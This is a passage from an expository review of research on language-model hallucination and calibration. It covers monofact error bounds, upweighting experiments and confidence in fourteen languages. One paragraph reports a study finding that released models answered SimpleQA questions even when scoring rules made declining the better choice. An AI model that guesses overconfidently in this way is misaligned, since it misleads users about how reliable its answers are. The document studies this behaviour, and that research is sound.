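Here n is the number of training documents, and s is defined so that there are at least e^s possible falsehoods for every fact.

With δ set to 0.01, the bound holds with 99% confidence. If the monofact rate is 20%, miscalibration is 5%, and there are a million documents and a billion falsehoods per fact, the third term is negligible and the last is 0.6 percentage points. At least 14.4% of the model's statements are then false. With a billion documents, the last term is close to zero and the bound is 15%. If miscalibration were 20% or more, the bound would not rule out a model that makes no false statements.

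The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution, that each contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and that none contains an error. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. Most of these conditions are more favourable than real training, so Kalai and Vempala expect real models to do worse, although they acknowledge that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, could lower the minimum error rate.

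The most restrictive assumption is that the training data contains no clue about which unseen statements are true. This is plausible for what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, but not for a comparison such as 17 < 252,395, which a model can work out from rules without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker version in which an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The third term is then multiplied by r, so a modest departure from the assumption changes the result only slightly.

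In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two instruction-tuned models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the monofact rate, here the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this rate rose, both models correctly proposed more materials that had been added to the database after the training data was collected. In a separate test on unseen materials from the original database, gpt-oss-20b made more correct proposals and more false ones. A model trained on data with a high monofact rate can thus produce more new statements, and how many of them are false depends on how well the model can guess.

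Under the original assumption, however, nearly every new statement is false. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration does not help a model avoid falsehoods if it still goes beyond its training data. If there are at most K facts and U unseen statements, the expected false share of the model's new statements is at least 1 − K/U, which is close to 1 when there are a billion falsehoods per fact. A model can avoid falsehoods in this setting by repeating only training statements, but then its miscalibration must be about as large as the monofact rate.

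### Calibrated statements and calibrated answers

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average true probability of z:

average of p(y) over all statements y with g(y) = z is z

Here g(y) is the model's probability of generating statement y, and p(y) is the probability of y in the distribution that produced the training data. Miscalibration is computed by grouping statements with similar values of g into bins and replacing each p(y) with its average over the bin. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and g(y), so it ranges from 0 to 1.

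Kalai and Vempala show that their bound can hardly be improved by describing a simple model that is almost perfectly calibrated. When the monofact rate is 20%, the model repeats statements from its training data 80% of the time, choosing each with equal probability. It picks an unseen statement at random the other 20% of the time. Almost 20% of its output is false, but if there are a trillion unseen statements, it generates each with a probability of only 0.2 in a trillion.

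The same thing can happen when a model answers questions. If it has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. Its confidence in whichever date it names is 0.3%, so it is perfectly calibrated in the sense used for questions and answers. Its semantic confidence, measured over 50 samples, would usually still be only about 4%, because the most common date would typically come up twice.

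A high error rate on rare facts therefore does not prove overconfidence. It can look like overconfidence because a reader sees only one of the 365 dates, worded just like a statement of Einstein's birthday. The reader can see how much probability the model assigned to that date only by checking the token probabilities or asking again.

A model that is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense can still be overconfident. For example, texts might give Anna's birthday twice as often as Ben's, and a model might mention the two birthdays in the same proportion. Suppose the model gives Anna's correct date a 50% probability and spreads the rest over the wrong dates, but for Ben puts nearly all the probability on a single wrong date. It is then about equally likely to generate the correct statement about Anna and the false one about Ben. In real text, the correct statement is twice as common as in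 the model's output and the false one never appears, so their average frequency in real text matches that in the model's output.

The remaining dates also nearly balance if Ben's correct date has the same small probability as each of Anna's wrong ones. The model's statements are therefore almost perfectly calibrated, even though it is nearly 100% confident in a wrong date for Ben, the rarer person, and only 50% confident in the right date for Anna, the more common one. This is another case of conditional miscalibration. The bins depend on a statement's probability, which combines how often the model mentions a person with its confidence in the date.

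Confident errors like the one about Ben could arise from limited memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies networks that must tell facts from non-facts with too little memory to store every fact exactly. The theory predicts that such a network will give some non-facts the same high confidence as facts, and a trained network with 15,145 parameters did so. These errors differ from those in Kalai and Vempala's example, which are spread thinly over many false statements, and counting false statements would not distinguish the two kinds of error.

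### Adding questions and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound by comparing generation with a classification task. The task is to sort a mixture of statements, half of them drawn from true text and half chosen at random from all possible falsehoods. A language model can do this if one labels a statement valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/F, where F is the number of falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then

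rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/F − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, rather than the chance that the bound fails, as it did earlier. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements labelled valid and the total probability the true distribution gives them.

The monofact result is a special case. If 20% of true text contains facts that the model cannot recognize, the model misclassifies 20% of the true half of the mixture, or 10% of the whole. Doubling this gives an error rate of at least 20%, before the small corrections.

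The misclassifications can also have other causes, such as a model badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the letters in a word, which is difficult for models that process text in larger pieces.

They also extend the monofact bound to questions and to training data that sometimes answers "I don't know". Instead of monofacts, they count questions that receive an actual answer exactly once in N training examples, and call their share of all examples the singleton rate. If every question has at least W wrong answers, then with 99% probability

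error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, W is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion training examples, the second and third terms are each about 0.5 points, so the error rate is at least about 19% minus δ. With a million examples, the third term is almost 12 points and the bound drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors therefore holds only for very large training sets.

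The new calibration term is weaker than ECE because it uses only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that it equals the slope of the training loss as one scales up the probabilities of all statements above the threshold. Pretraining should make this slope small, for the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibrated answers. However, errors on rare and common subjects can still cancel out.

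The bound also doesn't explain every error about obscure facts. A book or article usually appears in several catalogues, bibliographies and web pages, so few references should be singletons. Both papers suggest that invented references, like those in the study by Smith and colleagues, may instead result from models' limited ability to store their training data.

It also does not make errors inevitable after further training. A system could answer from a database when possible and otherwise reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' usual tests discourage that reply, because a wrong answer scores no worse.

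The revised version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests whether released models guess too readily. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the SimpleQA questions under scoring rules stated in the prompt. One rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and another only above 90%. Under both rules, all four models would have scored better by never answering, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right under the first and fewer than 90% under the second.

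This is much better evidence of overconfidence than a high error rate, because the models could have declined to answer. However, it measures the models' decisions rather than their token probabilities, and further training could have caused the overconfidence.

### Bigram models and films

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship between monofacts, miscalibration and false statements. It began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from only the one before it. These models are easy to study because their probabilities come directly from counts.

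Each fact consisted of an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, a genre and a year, taken from the film database IMDb. To control how often facts appeared, Miao and Kearns made a random number of copies of each, drawn from a Pareto distribution with the density

f(x) = γ / x^(γ+1), for x ≥ 1

Raising γ reduces the number of facts with many copies, until most have only a few. A bigram model was trained on 10,000 statements drawn from the copies and then generated another 10,000. A generated statement counted as false if it was not in the full set of facts, so a fact missing from the training statements still counted as true.

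As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. The theorem predicts a rise, but the share of false statements was only about half the monofact rate. Miscalibration also rose, which explains the difference. With 10,000 documents and 99% confidence, the sampling term in the bound is about 6 points, so a model with a monofact rate of 100% and 50% false statements must have a miscalibration of at least 44%.

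These bigram models were therefore far from calibrated when almost every fact was new. They probably repeated training statements much more often than an accurate model of the true distribution would. Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with invented biographies and found that every statement not copied from the training data was false. Models that looked at three or more preceding items rarely produced anything new. The slope of one half thus probably reflects how often a bigram model copies more than it reflects how language models behave in general.

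A bigram model can also make errors for a reason the theorem doesn't depend on. After generating a director's name, it chooses the genre without access to the film's title, so it can give one film the genre of another by the same director, even if the training data contains both films.

### Repeating a few examples

Miao and Kearns then made the models less calibrated while keeping the monofact rate of the original data fixed. Their method, selective upweighting, gives extra weight to a randomly chosen part of the training data. For a bigram model, this means adding one to the count of every pair of neighbouring items in the chosen statements. Upweighting 312 of 5,000 statements, about 6%, halved the rate of false statements in some cases, and the effect was largest at high monofact rates. Upweighting all the statements had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities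 unchanged.

The second set of experiments used four existing language models, fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies that each gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. Two were GPT-2 models, which are base models, and two were T5 models, which use one part of the network to read text and another to write it. The monofact rate, or the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. T5-Small, the smallest model, learned faster, made fewer false statements and was more accurate when its training data had fewer monofacts.

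The main test of upweighting used T5-Small and data with a monofact rate of 27.65%. Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, but miscalibration rose and stayed high.

Miao and Kearns measured accuracy separately, by asking the model for a person's birthday or other details. Accuracy improved slightly, then returned to about its level before the intervention. Without upweighting, it would have continued to improve slowly. They say the reduction came without a loss of accuracy, which is true relative to when the intervention began, but accuracy ended lower than it would have if training had finished normally.

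They report that upweighting significantly reduced false statements in 6 of 8 configurations (p < 0.01), the exceptions being those with a duplication factor of 1. However, the significance test in their results compares how miscalibration was distributed over the probability bins before and after upweighting, not rates of false statements. The test therefore shows that upweighting changed calibration in most configurations, which was its purpose, but not that it reliably reduced falsehoods.

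Late upweighting reduced false statements in both T5 models but increased them in both GPT-2 models. Upweighting at the start of training reduced GPT-2's false statements by 8 to 10% and did not change T5's final rate. Combining early and late upweighting improved none of the four models. GPT-2 is closer in design to current language models, so the 40% reduction is probably a poor guide to what upweighting would achieve in them.

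Miao and Kearns attribute the reductions to a shift of probability towards statements the model has learned well, which leaves less for uncertain ones. They say this makes the model overconfident in the repeated facts, meaning that it generates these true statements more often than they occur in the original distribution. A model that mentions Einstein's birthday twice as often as it should is miscalibrated, even if it always gives the right date. Higher miscalibration in these experiments therefore does not mean that the models became more confident in wrong answers.

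### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning on 10,000 biographies lets researchers control how often a model sees each fact, which would be extremely expensive in pretraining. But the models had already learned from other text, and the biographies followed a few fixed templates. A pretraining corpus states facts in many different ways and often implies one fact through another, so it is hard to determine which facts appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that under many power laws, a constant fraction of items appear once no matter how large the sample is. The monofact rate of a web corpus could therefore remain substantial, but neither they nor Miao and Kearns measured it.

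Calibration also depends on the number of passes through the data. Uzunoglu and colleagues normally trained their models on each example once per stage, and the ECE on materials was nearly the same at all monofact rates. When they repeated the second stage's data three or five times, the ECE rose with the monofact rate, and more monofacts no longer led to more correct proposals. Repeating rare examples can therefore harm calibration, although they compared whole training sets, not rare and common questions put to one model.

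In real models, poor recall probably causes many more errors than the bound requires. The theorem is compatible with a model that remembers every fact it has seen once. But Kandpal and colleagues found that even the largest BLOOM model usually failed on questions with around ten relevant training documents. This suggests that many of the rare facts that models get wrong were in the training data, but the models didn't learn them.

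Upweighting could make this worse for facts that are not repeated. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may start to mention the repeated facts too often. They suggest repeating monofacts instead of random examples, but did not test this. They report accuracy over all the biographies together, so a gain on the repeated 5% could hide a loss on the rest.

The researchers know exactly how many times each biography appeared in the training data, so their prompted questions would also work well for comparing confidence with accuracy at each frequency.

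## The same questions in fourteen languages

When researchers ask a model the same questions in another language instead of English, its confidence usually drops less than its accuracy. The clearest evidence is in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models in English and 13 other languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English, and confidence was 1.8 points lower. On questions that test knowledge, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3.

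All 25 models had further training after pretraining, so these results do not directly concern base models. A study that tested three smaller models before and after instruction tuning provides some evidence about base models. Its base models were already somewhat worse calibrated in Amharic than in English, but the largest errors appeared only after instruction tuning.

### Why matched questions matter

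The 25 models are decision models, trained to return a probability for each option in a list. A model's confidence is the probability it gives the option it chooses. A company might use such a model to choose which department should handle a customer's message. If the probability is above a threshold, the company's software sends the message to that department. Otherwise, it passes the message to a person. Thirteen of the models are based on Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, eight on Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, and two on its predecessor, Qwen3.5, which is the same size. The other two each combine a Gemma-based model and a Qwen-based one.

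Du and colleagues compared 1,880 English questions with 23,746 versions of the same questions in other languages. Without this matching, a Tamil test might contain harder questions than the English one. Accuracy would then be lower for a reason unrelated to language, and the hard-easy effect would make the models look more overconfident in Tamil. The researchers therefore excluded local school exams and other tests without an English counterpart.

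Grouping questions by language is also a fair test of the model, because the language is evident from the question. But matched questions are still harder for a model in languages it has learned less well, so the hard-easy effect could explain some or all of the remaining difference.

### Results by language and subject

The table shows eight of the 13 non-English languages. Changes are in percentage points relative to the same questions in English, averaged over the 25 models. The last column gives the accuracy of answers that meet a confidence threshold chosen to give 95% accuracy in English.

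| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Rise in overconfidence | Accuracy at the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 2.7 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 2.0 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 2.3 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 93.6% |
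| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 93.8% |
| All 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 1.6 | 92.6% |

Every model was less accurate in each of the other 13 languages than in English. Overconfidence rose in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language, including all 25 models in Swahili, Thai and Arabic. Average confidence was 0.4 points above accuracy in English, and the typical model was about 2 points overconfident in the other languages. That gap is small compared with the errors on birth years or basketball players.

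The errors were larger on knowledge questions, which come from school and university subjects. Accuracy fell by about 20 points in Tamil and 13 in Swahili. In Tamil, overconfidence rose by 8.4 points, so confidence must have fallen by roughly 12. These figures come from at most 200 questions per language. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence each fell by an average of 1.4 points.

The Tamil average combines two groups of models with very different results. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy across all subjects, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Overconfidence in Tamil rose by 5.3 points for the Qwen3.8 models and 1.5 for the Gemma 4 models. In Swahili, the two groups' accuracy losses were closer, at 9.3 and 5.8 points.

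Overconfidence does not always rise. The most accurate model overall, Jeffan-31B-1710, lost 3.0 points of accuracy in Tamil, but its confidence fell slightly more. Its overconfidence rose by only 0.1 points on average across the 13 languages.

### Using an English threshold in Tamil

For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers to the English questions were right. At the same threshold, only 90% of the accepted answers in Tamil were right. A company that chose its threshold by testing in English would therefore have an error rate of 10% among accepted answers in Tamil, twice the 5% rate in English.

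Miscalibration is only part of the reason. If a model is perfectly calibrated, then for any threshold t,

accuracy of accepted answers = average confidence of answers with confidence of at least t

This average depends on how far the model's confidence in the accepted answers exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and every accepted answer from a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of either 80% or 98%. If five out of six accepted answers in English have 98% confidence, 95% of the accepted English answers are right. If only half of the accepted answers in Tamil have 98% confidence, 89% of them are right. Calibration guarantees an accuracy of at least 80% in both languages, but not that the two accuracies are equal.

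In Tamil, raising the threshold until 95% of accepted answers are right reduces the share accepted from 80% to 60%. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would accept roughly 600 answers instead of 800, and about 30 of them would be wrong instead of 80. People would have to check 200 more answers, about 150 of which would be right.

The figure is this high partly because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil than in English. The AUROC was 89.5% on the English versions of the questions and 85.3% on the Tamil versions. Across all 13 languages, it fell from 88.9% to 86.7%.

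A company also needs labelled questions to find the new threshold. When Du and colleagues set the Tamil threshold with 50 labelled questions, 93.4% of the accepted answers to other questions were right. The figure was 94.5% with 200 and 94.8% with 500.

### Temperature scaling for each language

In temperature scaling, if p₁ is the probability of the chosen option, p_k that of option k and T the parameter, then

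corrected confidence = p₁^(1/T) / Σ_k p_k^(1/T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. For example, a T of 2 changes probabilities of 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%.

Du and colleagues fitted a separate T for each model and language on 500 labelled questions. The average ECE in the 13 languages fell from 4.1 to 2.9 points. In Tamil it fell from 5.0 to 2.7, and in Swahili from 4.3 to 3.1. Fitting T on only 50 questions did not lower the average.

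Reusing the English T was less effective on average, with an ECE of 3.8 points, and left the models 2.1 points underconfident. This was mostly because of the two Qwen3.5 models, whose ECE rose from 4.8 to 13.6 points and remained high even with a T for each language. The English T lowered ECE from 4.0 to 3.0 points for the Gemma 4 models and from 4.6 to 3.1 for the Qwen3.8 models. A correction fitted in English can therefore work reasonably well in other languages, but it needs to be checked for each model.

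Temperature scaling cannot repair the worse ranking of answers in Tamil. With two options, it keeps all the answers in the same order whatever T is, so a wrong answer with 90% confidence still ranks above a right one with 80%. With more options, some answers can change places, because the formula also depends on the options the model did not choose. But T is the same for every question in a language and contains no information about which answers are wrong.

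For the same reason, a single value of T cannot work for every subject in Tamil, where overconfidence rose by 8.4 points on knowledge questions but by at most one point on reasoning tasks.

These ECE figures are also a poor guide to which languages have the problem. Before any correction, ECE was 5.2 points in English and averaged 4.1 in the other languages, even though the models were more overconfident in those languages. This may be partly because several models were underconfident in English, so a shift towards overconfidence brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The researchers also pooled all subjects in each language for this calculation, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. When they instead calculated ECE for each task and averaged the results, it was 7.2 points in English and 9.5 in Swahili and Tamil.

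### Gemma 4 and Qwen before decision training

Du and colleagues also tested the three models that the decision models are built on. The table again shows percentage-point changes relative to English.

| Model | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy, 13 languages | Rise in overconfidence | Change in accuracy, Tamil | Change in accuracy, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.4% | −2.8 | 3.0 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
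| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | −6.0 | 2.5 | −21.4 | −14.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 84.8% | −5.1 | 2.5 | −16.3 | −10.6 |

These models were probably instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, although the researchers call them "untuned bases". The researchers put the prompts in a chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation, and switched off "thinking", the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Both steps are typical of work with instruction-tuned models. The researchers do not say whether the models had this training.

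Du and colleagues conclude that Qwen's weakness in Tamil "originates in pre-training". Their test shows that the weakness existed before the decision training, but instruction tuning could have contributed to it. The weakness also wasn't permanent, since the two published decision models built on Qwen3.5 lost only 4.6 points in Tamil.

Gemma 4's average confidence was 0.2 points higher in the other languages than in English, although its accuracy was lower. Its confidence may have had little room to change. Outside English, its accuracy was roughly 82% and its ECE was 17.1 points, which is about what one would expect at that accuracy from a model that is almost 100% confident in nearly every answer.

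The researchers then trained the three models themselves, usually on 24,000 examples of decisions. For Gemma 4, this reduced the rise in overconfidence from 3.0 points to between 1.1 and 2.1, depending on the languages in the training data, and lowered ECE to about 10 points, but its accuracy loss in other languages hardly changed. Including Tamil examples removed only part of Qwen3.8's accuracy loss in Tamil, which was 19.6 points after training on English alone, 13.9 when 2,000 of the examples were in Tamil, and 11.9 with 8,000.

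### Instruction tuning in high-resource languages

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of pretraining and later training separately. They trained the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on public collections of instructions and answers in high-resource languages, and tested each model before and after this training. They used two translated sets of exam questions, one in 29 languages with up to ten options per question and one in 42 languages with four. Each set has at least 12,000 questions per language, so chance has little effect on the results.

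The next table covers the test in 42 languages and one of the collections, OpenHermes. All figures are percentages or percentage points. The last column is for training with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

| Model | Language | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 42 | 32.6 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
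| Gemma 2 2B | English | 46.1 | 52.9 | 3.2 | 31.1 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Amharic | 26.8 | 28.1 | 7.1 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | All 42 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | English | 57.6 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Amharic | 25.6 | 27.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All 42 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 60.3 | 62.7 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
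| Llama 3.1 8B | Amharic | 29.2 | 29.7 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

All three base models had an ECE at least twice as high in Amharic as in English. Their Amharic accuracy was barely better than guessing, which tends to make a model look slightly overconfident. The highest of four probabilities that sum to one is at least 25%, and usually a little more, while a guess is right 25% of the time. Mistral's accuracy was 25.6%, so its average confidence can't have been more than 0.6 points below its accuracy. Its ECE of 7.2 points therefore probably reflects mild overconfidence.

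Instruction tuning then raised average ECE in all three models, while average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.6 points. In Amharic, Gemma's ECE rose from 7.1 to 18.7 points, but its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues do not tabulate average confidence, but their reliability diagrams for Yoruba show it increasing after tuning while accuracy stays about the same.

This effect is not specific to low-resource languages, since ECE rose more in English than in Amharic in all three models. Training in high-resource languages makes models more confident in every language but improves their accuracy very little in Amharic or Yoruba.

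The results in 29 languages are less uniform. With OpenHermes, Gemma's average accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.3%, and its ECE rose from 4.0 to 17.1 points. Mistral's ECE fell slightly, from 15.0 to 13.2 points.

Normally, the training target gives the next token in the example a probability of 100%. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 lowers this to about 90% and spreads the remaining 10% equally over the whole vocabulary. Smoothing removed most of the increase in ECE in the table, with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the training data did not include the low-resource languages.

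Smoothing does not always help. When Mistral was trained on another collection, Alpaca, its ECE in Amharic rose from 14.4 points without smoothing to 20.4 with a rate of 0.1 and 32.1 with a rate of 0.2. Du and colleagues report that smoothing made their decision models slightly worse, with overconfidence rising by 1.8 points outside English, compared with 1.1 without smoothing. But they treat differences of less than one point as noise, so this result is inconclusive.

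### Languages with more or less training text

Researchers have known since 2022 that calibration tends to be worse in languages with less text. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues believe their 2022 paper, *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, was the first study of the question. They fine-tuned two masked models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, on English examples of four tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, XLM-R's ECE was 7.3 points in English, 13.3 on average in the other languages and 19.1 in Swahili.

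Across languages, the correlation between XLM-R's ECE and the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text was −0.80 on this task, and between −0.41 and −0.85 on the other three. But ECE correlated about as strongly with a language's grammatical similarity to English. Each task covers at most 15 languages, so it is hard to separate the two explanations. None of the tasks mainly tests factual knowledge.

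A temperature fitted only on English data halved XLM-R's average error in the other languages, from 13.3 to 6.7 points. Ahuja and colleagues reduced it to 4.9 by combining temperature scaling with label smoothing, still without using examples in those languages.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight newer model families, most of them instruction-tuned, on exam questions in 15 languages. The models chose among the letters A to D, and confidence was the probability of the chosen letter. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and for Aya, a model designed for many languages. The middle row is recalculated from the figures for individual languages because the published average for high-resource languages includes English.

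| Languages | Llama accuracy | Llama ECE | Aya accuracy | Aya ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 4.6 | 57% | 20.7 |
| Eight other high-resource languages | 45% | 23.8 | 51% | 24.7 |
| Six low-resource languages | 36% | 23.0 | 38% | 29.6 |

For Llama, the main difference was between English and everything else. It was no better calibrated in German, Korean and the other high-resource languages than in the low-resource group, which includes Yoruba but also Hindi and Arabic. The writing system mattered more. The average ECE was 17.7 points in the eight other languages that use the Latin alphabet and 31.2 in the six that do not. (The published averages count Swahili and Yoruba as non-Latin, although both use the Latin alphabet, so these are also recalculated.)

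In a second test, with reading-comprehension questions in 122 language varieties, Llama was about as well calibrated in Yoruba as in English, with an ECE of 4.4 points in Yoruba and 4.0 in English, even though its accuracy was only 31% in Yoruba and 88% in English. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.59 between the amount of web text in a language and the Brier score. Because the Brier score depends heavily on accuracy, this correlation does not show that calibration itself gets worse at the same rate.

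### Underconfidence in Llama 3

On the exam questions, Llama was underconfident outside English, the opposite of what Du and colleagues found for most of their models. Its average confidence was 34.5% and its accuracy 41.2%. Aya was overconfident in all languages.

Some of Llama's underconfidence may come from the answer format. If the probabilities of the four letters sum to one, the highest can't be below 25%. Llama's average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese, so it must have given some probability to other tokens. Mistral had a more obvious problem of this kind in Bengali, where it got 0.1% of the questions right, although guessing among the letters would give about 25%.

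One of the published calibration errors is also too large to be correct. ECE cannot exceed the average absolute difference between an answer's confidence and its outcome (1 or 0). For Llama in Chinese, this average is 36 points according to the published confidence figures, but the reported ECE is 41.9.

On open-ended factual questions, Llama was instead overconfident in Japanese. It answered 18.4% of them correctly, and its ECE was 45.3 points when confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Underconfidence can account for at most 18.4 points of this error, since confidence can't be below zero. Llama's average confidence therefore exceeded its accuracy by at least 45.3 − 2 × 18.4 = 8.5 points. Whether a model looks over- or underconfident in a language can thus depend on the type of question and the measure of confidence.

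### Confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues also measured confidence inside the network. They applied the model's output step to the hidden states of earlier layers and recorded the probability of the final answer at each layer. In English, Llama's calibration improved up to the last of its 32 layers. In most other languages, it was best somewhere after layer 24 and then got worse.

Using the best single layer for all languages reduced Llama's average ECE on the exam questions from 22.4 to 14.3 points. Choosing a set of layers for each language and averaging their probabilities reduced it to 6.0. The same approach reduced the ECE of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 23.5 to 6.1 points. This approach requires labelled questions in each language, and the researchers used 1,000.

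For Llama, the earlier layers also ranked answers better. The AUROC was 64% with the final layer, both before and after temperature scaling, and 71% with the best single layer. The network evidently contained information about which answers were right that the final probabilities did not reflect. Aya's AUROC fell from 68% to 67%, so not every model benefits.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mostly in English adapts the final layers to English at the expense of other languages. They tested mainly instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear whether this would happen during pretraining or later training. Repeating the measurements on a base model and its instruction-tuned version could show when the difference appears.

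### Translation and understanding

Translation accounts for part of the difference between languages. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, translated 21% of the non-English questions that Du and colleagues used. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on these, compared with 4.1 on questions that people had translated or written. The two groups contain different tasks and languages, so the researchers also had GPT-6 translate two tests that people had already translated.

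The models did better on the GPT-6 translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On reading comprehension in Tamil, accuracy was 83.5% with the human translation and 92.6% with the GPT-6 translation, while accuracy in English was 98.8%. Overconfidence was 3.9 points with the human translation and 0.6 points with the GPT-6 translation.

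Du and colleagues conclude that tests translated by language models understate the problem, probably because they stay close to the English wording. That is plausible, but mistakes in human translations would exaggerate the problem. Suppose a model is right on 90% of four-option questions with 90% confidence, and translation errors make the answer key wrong for 2% of them. The model would appear about 1.7 points overconfident, slightly more than the average rise in the study. No native speaker reviewed the GPT-6 translations, so it is hard to say whether they or the human translations are closer to what Tamil speakers would write.

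Tokenisation affects Du and colleagues' results less, because most of their questions require only a letter or another short label. If Japanese names split into more tokens than English ones, the geometric mean would inflate Llama's confidence more in Japanese on open-ended questions. But tokenisation probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two languages, because when Llama stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 9, its ECE was still 26.9 points in English and 55.7 in Japanese.

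A model that knows a fact can still answer wrongly in Tamil because it did not understand the question. The Qwen3.8 decision models lost 33 points of accuracy in Tamil on knowledge questions, but they also lost 18 points on reading tasks, where the text contains the necessary information. Much of the loss on knowledge questions may therefore come from poor Tamil rather than missing facts. One could test this by adding a Tamil passage that states the answer to each knowledge question. A model that still failed would be having trouble with the language.

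Matched questions also tend to be about facts that are well documented in English, because most of these tests started in English. An American court case may come up often in English text and rarely in Tamil text, while the reverse may be true of a Tamil poet. Comparing confidence with accuracy on questions written in Tamil and translated into English would show whether overconfidence depends on the language of the question or the language in which people write about the fact.
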